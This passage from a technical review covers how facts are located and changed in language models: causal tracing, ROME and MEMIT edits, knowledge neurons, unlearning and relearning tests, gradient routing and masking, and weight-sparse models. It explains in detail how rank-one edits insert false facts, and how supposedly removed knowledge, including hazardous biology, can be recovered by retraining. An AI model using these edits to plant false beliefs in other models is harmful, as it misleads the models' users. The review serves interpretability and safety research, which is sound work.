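$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.5, for example, its effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the drop caused by the noise. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps the states that carry enough information to recover the answer.

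Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% without noise and 8.5% with it. Some states at the end of the prompt had large effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. A second group of states with large effects, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, was unexpected. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points on average.

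To see what produced these states, the researchers restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the answer to the end of the prompt.

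This is localisation only in a loose sense. If ten layers have to contribute before the effect is visible, the fact is spread over several layers. Causal tracing also restores whole activation vectors, so it can't show how many units within a vector hold the fact. The average hides exceptions, such as the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, for which the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

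### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing facts in a model with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats $W$, the weight matrix that turns an MLP's neuron activations $k$ into its output, as a memory that returns the value $Wk$ when given the key $k$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME edits one middle layer in three steps.

1. It computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle", with 50 different random texts in front of it.
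2. It searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the weights so that the key returns the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together on ordinary text, and the edit uses it to protect other facts. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two facts, with keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Both keys use the first neuron, so an edit that responded to that neuron alone would change both facts equally. Here $C$ is the sum of the two keys' outer products, and $C^{-1}k_*$ for the first fact is $(1,-1)$. The dot product of this vector with $(1,1)$ is 0, so the second fact keeps its old value. If a layer stores more facts than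 it has neurons, no edit can avoid all the other keys, so some interference remains.

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. The edit is therefore confined to one layer and one direction of activation, but not to a few units. Nearly every weight in the edited matrix changes unless $C^{-1}k_*$ contains many zeros.

To evaluate the edits, the researchers built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. They repeated the test with paraphrased prompts and checked whether similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, kept their correct answers. The table shows results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately.

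| Method | Edit succeeds | Succeeds on paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Rank-one edit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Unrestricted fine-tuning damaged related facts, and restricted fine-tuning often failed on new wordings. The rank-one edit largely avoided both problems. When the researchers tried it at different tokens and layers, it generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. They took the close match with the average trace as confirmation of where the model stores facts.

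### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing also predicts editing success for individual facts. If it does, and the trace for one fact peaks at layer 5 and the trace for another at layer 17, editing each fact at its own peak layer should work better.

The researchers used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer by restoring five neighbouring MLP outputs and taking the highest value over all tokens. For many facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. The researchers then applied ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their rewrite score is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

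At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and used regression to predict the rewrite score. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% must come from the difference between the last layer and the others. Edits at the last layer are expected to fail, because ROME changes the output at the subject's last token, and no later attention can carry that change to the end of the prompt.

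The paraphrase scores are better evidence because they varied more within layers. Layer choice explained only 27.9% of their variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The researchers also found no useful relationship when they used a second dataset, tested GPT-2 XL, or located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

A further check covered the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces. If most facts are spread over many layers, any edit will affect part of the fact, which could hide the benefit of choosing the right place. Tracing should therefore matter more for the concentrated facts, but it added only 0.2 points to the variance explained.

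### Editing tasks closer to tracing

Inserting a false answer is a different task from recovering a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried variants of the editing task that are closer to tracing. They used four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads a similar update over several layers), fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance in rewrite scores that tracing provided under any of the four methods.

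| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Produce a new false answer | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Produce the answer that noise caused | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
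| Fact forcing | Noised | Make the true answer more likely | 3.2 points |

The relationship was strongest for fact forcing, which uses the same noised input and target as causal tracing. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noised input, since the other tasks cover the remaining differences. But fact forcing has little practical use, and even there the choice of layer alone explained 63% of the variance, and adding tracing results explained another 3.2 percentage points.

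The result for erasure is more troubling because deleting a fact seems to require knowing where it is, while overwriting one might work from many places. In this experiment, however, "erasing" meant lowering the true answer's probability on a prompt, which an editor can also do by hiding the fact without deleting it.

Tracing was still useful as a general guide. ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, as tracing suggested. But using an individual fact's trace to choose which layer to edit did not work. Researchers often skip that step. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies ROME to moral judgements at an editing toolkit's default layer, without tracing.

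### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, because a large enough addition to the residual stream can outweigh what earlier layers wrote or later layers will write. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." ROME edits are especially likely to override other layers because the method searches for an output vector that produces the desired answer.

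Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same idea on a model's behaviour. They adapted alignment training to find the best edit at a given location. In one example, edits at random locations worked as well as training the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. This also weakens the argument that ROME's success confirms where facts are stored.

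Another explanation is that causal tracing examines activations, while an edit changes weights. The hidden state at layer 15 contains everything the first 15 layers have added, so restoring it shows that the answer is available there, but not which weights supplied it.

The model may also store the same fact in several places. Restoring one copy can then recover the answer while the others stay corrupted, and overriding one copy can change the answer while the others stay intact. The four test codes show how much the results of tracing and editing can differ. In the table, corruption replaces each unit's value with a coin flip. The reader from the ablation example is used, and it needs at least two active units to output 1 for either kind of copy.

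| Code | Accuracy, all corrupted | Accuracy, one unit restored | Can flipping one unit reverse the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 50% | 100% for unit 1, 50% for the rest | Only unit 1 |
| Copied | 50% | 69% | No |
| Noisy copies | 50% | 59% | Only if the vote is close |
| Parity | 50% | 50% | Yes, any unit |

In the parity code, no unit has any tracing effect, yet an editor can change the output through any of them. In the copied code, every unit has some tracing effect, but flipping one does not change the output. This limit on single-unit edits depends on the units being binary. If the reader adds up the units and an editor can set one of them to any number, setting it to −2 changes the output when three copies are on, and setting it to 2 does so when three are off. A rank-one edit can similarly choose values other than 0 and 1.

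Tracing resembles measuring the reading count used for the test codes, with the rest of the model as the reader, because it tests which components are enough to recover the answer. Setting components to zero is closer to measuring the removal count. An edit can override an answer through any component with enough influence on the output, even if both counts are high. This interpretation would explain why Hase and colleagues found that neither restoring nor zeroing components predicted which edits worked, but none of these studies measured both counts for the same facts.

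### Knowledge neurons

Causal tracing locates facts in layers, but Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to locate them in individual MLP neurons. They gave BERT prompts with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer. If a neuron's normal activation is $\bar{w}$, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when its activation is $w$, the score is

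$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar{w})\,d\alpha.$$

They approximate the integral by raising the activation from 0 to its normal value in 20 steps. The exact integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the drop in $P$ from setting that neuron alone to zero. The score therefore has the same weakness as single-unit ablation and would be 0 for each unit of a fully redundant copied code.

For each prompt, the researchers kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. From these, they kept only neurons that appeared for most wordings of the same fact, to exclude those that respond to a particular phrasing. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Because the researchers had adjusted the threshold until the average fell between two and five, this result doesn't show that four neurons are enough to represent a fact.

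Setting all of a fact's knowledge neurons in BERT to zero lowered the correct answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. With a fact's knowledge neurons zeroed, the correct answer typically kept about 71% of its original probability, so BERT must have had other ways to produce it.

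Changing facts was harder. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output weights of about four neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. The top prediction changed in 48.5% of cases, and it became the intended answer in 34.4%. The same operation on random neurons never produced the intended answer. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 28.7% of cases after a knowledge-neuron edit, compared with 22.2% before it.

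Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations, such as everyone's place of birth, by setting the output weights of 20 neurons to zero. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds the right answer less likely. The edit for places of birth raised perplexity by 107% on that relation and by only 1% on others. The edit for work locations raised it by 141% on that relation and by 10% on others. Work locations are a better test because their perplexity was 58 before the edit. For places of birth it was already 1,450, so there was little reliable knowledge to erase.

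### Facts or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar, where it's easier to define a correct edit. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". The search found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Setting it to zero made plural words less likely in general, including "two", "both" and "several", which the search had not covered.

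Removing these neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect word, despite the apparently strong localisation. Niu and colleagues say that information is highly concentrated in the neurons, but the rest of the model still determines the final choice. The French neuron in Gurnee and colleagues' largest model was similar. BERT's plural neuron also affected words such as "scattered", which can describe singular nouns but more often goes with plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron tracks which words occur together, not a grammatical rule.

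They also tested whether ROME changes a fact or only how the model completes a particular sentence. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. An edit that made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache did not change its recommendation for tooth pain. In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of the original prompts but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms.

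These failures occur because ROME attaches the new value to a key computed from the subject. "Tooth pain" produces a different key from "toothache", and a statement that begins with "Ottawa" doesn't produce the key for Canada. Meng and colleagues had already pointed out that their edits work in only one direction, so the reverse statement needs a second edit.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that editing one pattern leaves related ones unchanged. Whether the whole collection of patterns counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. Either way, making a consistent change requires finding and editing more than one pattern.

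Better search methods can find more relevant neurons. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports that the neurons it identified were more effective for suppressing facts about images than those chosen by an earlier method. Using the earlier method's neurons did the least damage to other facts, apparently because those neurons had little to do with any particular fact.

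### Several edits in one model

Meng and colleagues designed ROME to change one fact at a time. A second edit can disturb the first, because they calculate $C$ in advance and it gives no special protection to facts edited later. If the edits have keys $k_1$ and $k_2$, the share of the second change that leaks into the first fact is

$$\frac{k_2^{\top}C^{-1}k_1}{k_2^{\top}C^{-1}k_2}.$$

Suppose this share is 5% for every pair of edits, and the edits are equally large and point in unrelated directions. After 100 more edits, the combined disturbance to the first fact would be about half the size of one edit, because the sum of unrelated changes grows with the square root of their number. If the edits all pointed the same way, the disturbance would be five times the size of one edit. Editing many facts about similar subjects is therefore riskier than one would expect from the single-edit scores.

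The same group developed MEMIT to address this problem. It inserts many facts together and divides the change among several layers. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, spreading out the change didn't make tracing more useful, even when the edited layers exactly matched those restored during tracing. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studies ROME, MEMIT and two later methods in a two-layer model. Tracing showed a larger effect for the first MLP, so the researchers edited that one. With so few layers, editing each MLP separately and comparing the results would be an easy way to check this choice.

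An inserted change can be easier to locate than the original fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the rank-one form of ROME's update can reveal the edited layer. Because this form is a property of the update, it does not show where the model had stored the old answer.

### Unlearning and relearning

To correct an answer, it may be enough to override the old one. Unlearning has the stricter goal of removing knowledge so that nobody can recover it. A surviving copy matters even if the model never uses it in ordinary conversation.

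Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing identifies the wrong components for editing facts. They distinguish two stages of recalling a fact. In the lookup stage, MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream, such as the sport an athlete plays. In the extraction stage, later components turn that information into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to pick out the extraction components, which many facts share. Damaging these components can stop the model from answering even though its activations still contain the sport.

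The researchers tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using two datasets. The first covered 1,567 athletes in three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. The answers in the second dataset, CounterFact, are too varied for such a probe, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer, then looked for the MLPs with the most influence on those components.

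The researchers fine-tuned only the chosen components so that the model would give new answers, while also training them to preserve other facts and ordinary text prediction. They compared this with fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, all MLPs, a random selection of MLPs, or the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random sets contained equal numbers of parameters, so size didn't cause the differences between them.

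Their most informative test was relearning. They retrained each edited model on the correct answers for half the edited facts and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's, so if correct answers return for the untrained half, the model probably still had the information, and retraining may only have repaired the extraction stage. Guessing among three sports also produces some correct answers, so comparing methods is more informative than any one score.

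Models edited in the lookup layers relearned the old answers more slowly or not at all. They were also less likely to give the old answers to multiple-choice questions, and their internal information, as measured by probes, had moved further towards the new answers. Editing components chosen for their effects on the output often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' doubts about tracing.

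The two studies are consistent because they measure different kinds of success. Hase and colleagues show that an editor can override an answer from many different layers, while Guo and colleagues show that the choice of layers can affect whether the old answer comes back. In the second study, a better understanding of the mechanism helped, but it required analysing the lookup layers by hand for each dataset.

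A relearning test also resembles the removal count more closely than an ordinary editing test does. An unlearned model that quickly recovers may be like the copied code with one copy left, which a retrained reader can still use. Guo and colleagues didn't count how many components held each fact, so this comparison is also an interpretation. Slow relearning could mean either that the information was gone or that what remained was hard for the model to use.

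### Can localisation improve unlearning?

Guo and colleagues edited sets of 16 or 64 facts. In one test, they edited 64 CounterFact facts in four successive groups of 16, so that each group could have its own set of components. This is still far from removing a whole subject area. Guo and colleagues also cite a study from the same year by Hong and colleagues, who looked for traces of supposedly forgotten knowledge in a model's activations and found that existing methods left them behind. Targeting the MLPs that contained these traces didn't remove them either, unless the method had information that a real user would lack.

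Researchers have proposed many other ways to choose what to change. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DEPN, which uses gradients to find neurons linked to private information, and a method by Hong and colleagues that searches MLP weights for vectors that encode a concept. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also covers WAGLE, which scores individual weights by balancing forgetting against the model's other abilities, and CLUE, which starts from circuits. *SIMU* (2025) notes that most work of this kind has used models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and that how well the methods transfer to models that generate text is largely unknown.

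Another possible obstacle is entanglement, where the knowledge to be forgotten shares structure with knowledge the model should keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning method fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods it tried, less entangled models gave a better balance between forgetting and retaining. This is evidence that a model's representations affect how cleanly it can unlearn, but it doesn't show that finding the right components in an entangled model would solve the problem.

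Localisation methods are difficult to test because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that treating one attribution method's output as the correct location and testing another method against it only measures whether the two agree. It also cites earlier findings that success in unlearning doesn't depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. The paper's testbed fixes which parameters will store the knowledge before the model sees the data, so the correct location is known.

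## Training a network to keep a feature in chosen units

Researchers can avoid searching for a feature after training if they decide beforehand which units will hold it. Ordinary training doesn't let them choose, because every example can adjust every weight that contributed to the network's output. The most direct solution is to restrict which weights each example can adjust. Two looser methods are to keep most of a model's weights at zero and to penalise attention that spreads over too many words, but neither assigns features to particular units.

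With any of these methods, a feature can end up in other units as well as the intended ones. Poor answers about a topic don't rule this out, since some models in the previous section's unlearning tests easily relearned facts that had supposedly been deleted.

### Blocking gradients

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the computation of a network's output alone and change only how the network learns from its errors. For each example, they choose a mask $m$ with one number per unit, usually 0 or 1, and replace the activation vector $a$ with

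$$m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit, and $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The two terms add up to $a$, so the mask doesn't change the output. The example's gradient can update the weights that feed a unit only if the unit's mask is 1.

In one experiment, the researchers trained an autoencoder with a 32-unit code on images of handwritten digits. Images of 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 units, and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16. The training penalised large activations, and it also penalised correlations between the two halves of the code. To find out what the last 16 units encoded, the researchers trained a separate decoder to rebuild images of all ten digits from those units alone. The table shows the decoder's average error per pixel.

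| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| On 5–9 only, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Routing only, with one main decoder per digit group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing for 5–9 only, with a stronger penalty | 0.23 | 0.13 |

With both routing and penalties, the decoder reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The decoder was trained specifically to recover information about the lower digits, so its failure is direct evidence that those 16 units had lost most of it. A more powerful decoder might still have recovered some.

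Routing alone did not remove the information. Even an autoencoder trained without the digits 0 to 4 encoded them well enough for a decoder to rebuild them. A mask controls which images train a unit, but every image still passes through all 32 units, and the digits share many strokes. The penalty on activations pushes a unit towards zero on images that can be rebuilt without it, which removes this incidental information.

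The clean separation also depended on the settings. Other settings usually produced a measurable difference between the two groups of digits, but the difference was less obvious in the rebuilt images. When the researchers applied the method to a 34-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, it separated the two halves of the classes but substantially reduced accuracy. They attribute most of the drop to the routing itself.

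### What happens to data without labels

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing, which needs labels, is useful even when some of the unwanted data has none, because the chosen units tend to absorb what the network learns from that data. If all the unwanted data were labelled, developers could delete it before training instead.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a network's output is $a+b$, where $a$ comes from the chosen units and $b$ from the rest, and the correct output is 1. A labelled example adjusts only $a$, while an unlabelled one adjusts $a$ and $b$ equally. If one example in five is unlabelled, $a$ moves five times as far as $b$, and training stops at $a = 5/6$ and $b = 1/6$. Deleting the chosen units then leaves a sixth of the output. If the researcher had instead discarded the labelled examples and trained only $b$ on the remaining fifth, $b$ would have reached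 1 with enough unlabelled examples.

In the last row of the digit table, images of 0 to 4 could train all 32 units, as unlabelled images would. The decoder's error on these images was 0.23, so the last 16 units still held much less information about 0 to 4 than they did without routing. This required a stronger penalty, and the error on 5 to 9 also rose.

Cloud and colleagues then tried to remove a topic from a 28-million-parameter language model. They trained it on simple children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and routed words typical of the forest stories to them. For a word such as "tree", the mask on the original units was −0.75, which trained those units to predict the word less well. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on 64 other stories to repair the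 damage.

When only some of the forest stories had labels, routing raised the model's loss on forest stories more than filtering out the labelled ones did. The advantage remained after retraining on 64 forest stories. When all the forest stories had labels, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did no better than RMU once the researchers accounted for the general damage routing had caused. RMU fine-tunes a trained model to corrupt its activations on unwanted text.

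That damage grew with the amount of data they routed, and it shows in the sample stories. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained without forest stories wrote fluently about a shiny character called Bob, while the routed model wrote partly ungrammatical text about birds and ice cream. The routed model's higher loss may therefore reflect broken language as well as missing knowledge.

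Another of their baselines supports the explanation of absorption. In this baseline, each layer had one MLP for labelled forest stories and another for everything else. The forest MLP never ran on unlabelled stories, so it could not reduce the error on them. Deleting the forest MLP removed the topic only when every forest story had a label.

A larger test used a model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general text, then retrained it for 20 steps on two documents from a collection about hazardous biology. The table shows how much higher the loss was than the original model's.

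| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 tokens | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| General web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

The second row shows that the effect extended beyond the labelled tokens. But deletion initially damaged performance on general text more than on biology, and this reversed only after the repair, which used general text. Deleting the same number of neurons from an unrouted model and repairing it in the same way would show how much of the final difference came from routing. Retraining on two documents is also a mild test of whether someone could recover the knowledge.

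Cloud and colleagues also used routing to control networks in two other experiments. In the first, they routed the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. The entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed, and adding a number to it made the model write about California. The entry therefore influences the topic, but other entries may also encode it. In the second, an agent learned to walk to one kind of square and avoid another, and the researchers disabled the part of the network that sought the unwanted kind. They measured only the agent's behaviour. With labels for 5% of the squares, the agent performed about as well as agents that had six times as many labels and no routing.

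### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) moved the mask from units to parameters. Blocking the gradient at a unit changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. It also protects only the weights leading into the unit, not those leading out, so unwanted data can still alter weights that remain after deletion. Selective gradient masking computes all the gradients as usual, then discards the ones for parameters that the example must not change.

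In every layer, the researchers reserved 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for the unwanted topic. Text labelled as unwanted updated only the reserved parameters. For some of the text labelled as wanted, they set the reserved parameters to zero while the model made its predictions, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the model normally on all other text. After training, they permanently set the reserved parameters to zero.

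They first trained models on stories in English and Spanish and removed the models' knowledge of Spanish. At every nonzero rate of missing labels, their method removed more of this knowledge than either filtering or the earlier form of gradient routing, but it did less well on English than filtering. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, the masked model finished with roughly the same English loss as the filtered model had 80% of the way through training.

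To measure how much the remaining parameters learned from unlabelled Spanish, they defined

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same Spanish loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}.$$

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

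This figure could be too low. Leakage is calculated from the loss, so anything that makes the model worse in general also lowers the measured leakage of Spanish. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers correct for losses that are high only because the model gives Spanish words extremely low probabilities, but they omitted that correction here. Leakage fell as they increased model size from 8 to 64 million parameters, but size may not be the only cause, because they also used more training data and the reserved part became a smaller share of the model.

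The researchers also examined absorption through the gradients. When they switched off all masking, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the reserved parameters than English text did, but the two languages produced updates of similar size in the other parameters. The researchers suggest that an update's direction matters as well as its size, which would explain why leakage was still low, but they leave the question open.

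### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled whole articles, so articles with other labels still contained plenty of biology. A weak filter deleted only the biology articles, while a strict filter also deleted those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

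The researchers expressed each model's loss as a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They wanted a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else. They also counted how many steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text it took to bring each model's biology loss back to that of an ordinary model.

| Method | Penalty on biology | On related sciences | On other topics | Steps to relearn biology |
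|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The researchers kept total compute fixed, so the filtered models trained on more text about other topics, which is why their penalties on those topics are negative. The paper reports masking's penalty on other topics as 5% in one place and 6% in another. Masking preserved more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter did, and it removed slightly more knowledge of biology.

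The relearning result is the best evidence that the other parameters held little biology knowledge. A model treated with RMU recovered in 50 steps, which suggests that it had kept most of its knowledge. The masked model took as long to recover as one that had never trained on the deleted articles. Its later recovery matched that of the weakly filtered model once the researchers allowed for its weaker general performance. The remaining parameters therefore seem to hold about as little biology knowledge as if the labelled articles had never been in the training data. This is an inference from loss, and training a new decoder on the remaining activations, as in the digit experiment, would test it more directly.

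Masking could also give a developer two models from one training run, one with the unwanted knowledge and one without. With full masking, though, the model that kept the knowledge had learned biology inefficiently, with a compute penalty of 85%. Relaxing some of the masks made learning considerably more efficient and still allowed strong removal. With either kind of masking, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The researchers regard their experiments as a proof of concept because their models are far smaller than current commercial ones and too weak for tests of dangerous capabilities.

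### Keeping most weights at zero

Routing isolates one topic that the researcher chooses in advance. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from a group at OpenAI, describes a training method meant to make every feature easier to locate without assigning features to particular units. After each training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep shrinks during training, reaching about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allow only about one activation in four to be non-zero.

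Limiting the number of connections should discourage redundancy. If a feature has four copies, the layers before and after need connections to all four, which leaves fewer for everything else. Dropout, by contrast, favours spare copies.

The group trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of components that could still do the task when all the others were fixed at their average activation. When a sparse and a dense model had equal overall prediction loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections.

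The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. Together, these components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the researchers think someone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task.

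Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct, and very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

They describe the bracket circuit with 7 nodes and 4 connections, but they simplified it partly by hand. In a few cases, they deleted components that seemed redundant and strengthened the remaining ones to compensate. Their description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The unmodified model therefore uses more units for this task than they describe, and they warn that merging components in this way can hide superposition. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, although less than in dense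 models.

Fixing all components outside a circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, but fixing only those inside the circuit severely impaired it. As with Arora and colleagues' circuits in Llama, this identifies units the model uses but doesn't rule out unused copies elsewhere. Finding those would again require training a new reader on the other units.

At a fixed total size, making a model's weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding units while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better. Sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones.

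They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations from one model to the other. The training rewarded correct text prediction when the computation switched between models partway through. In a four-layer example, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

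These two cases show that a single unit in a sparse model can correspond to a direction that influences a dense model. The dense model may still spread that direction over many units, and the bridge is a learned translation between the models that could introduce structure of its own. The researchers call these results preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights instead of circuits. It tests the OpenAI coding model, a second pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M as a dense comparison. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. This extends the earlier finding to another sparse model. Studying single weights also avoids choosing a task first, which matters because one weight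 can do different things in different circuits.

### Localist language models

A third approach applies the older debate's term "localist" to attention. *Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) proposes dividing the input into blocks of related words and penalising the weights that let an attention head attend to words outside the relevant block. The strength of the penalty can be adjusted with a setting called a locality dial.

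The framework measures success by attention entropy, the entropy of a head's attention weights over the available words. Attention entropy doesn't show how many units hold a feature, because a head that attends to a single word has zero entropy even if the vector it reads from that word spreads the feature over the whole layer.

The main result is an upper limit on this entropy,

$$H \leq \log |A| + O(e^{-\delta/\tau}),$$

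where $A$ is a set of representative words in the correct block, $\tau$ controls how sharply attention favours the best match, and $\delta$ is the margin by which the correct block matches better than any other. With four representative words, the first term is 2 bits. At the settings Diederich suggests for a localist model, $\delta = 2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the exponential is $e^{-20}$, which is negligible.

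However, the result assumes the margin, and attention with a large margin is concentrated almost by definition. The proof also needs the margin to hold for each word, but the framework requires it only on average. If the margin were 5 for half the words and −1 for the second half, the average would be 2, but the second half would attend mainly to the wrong block.

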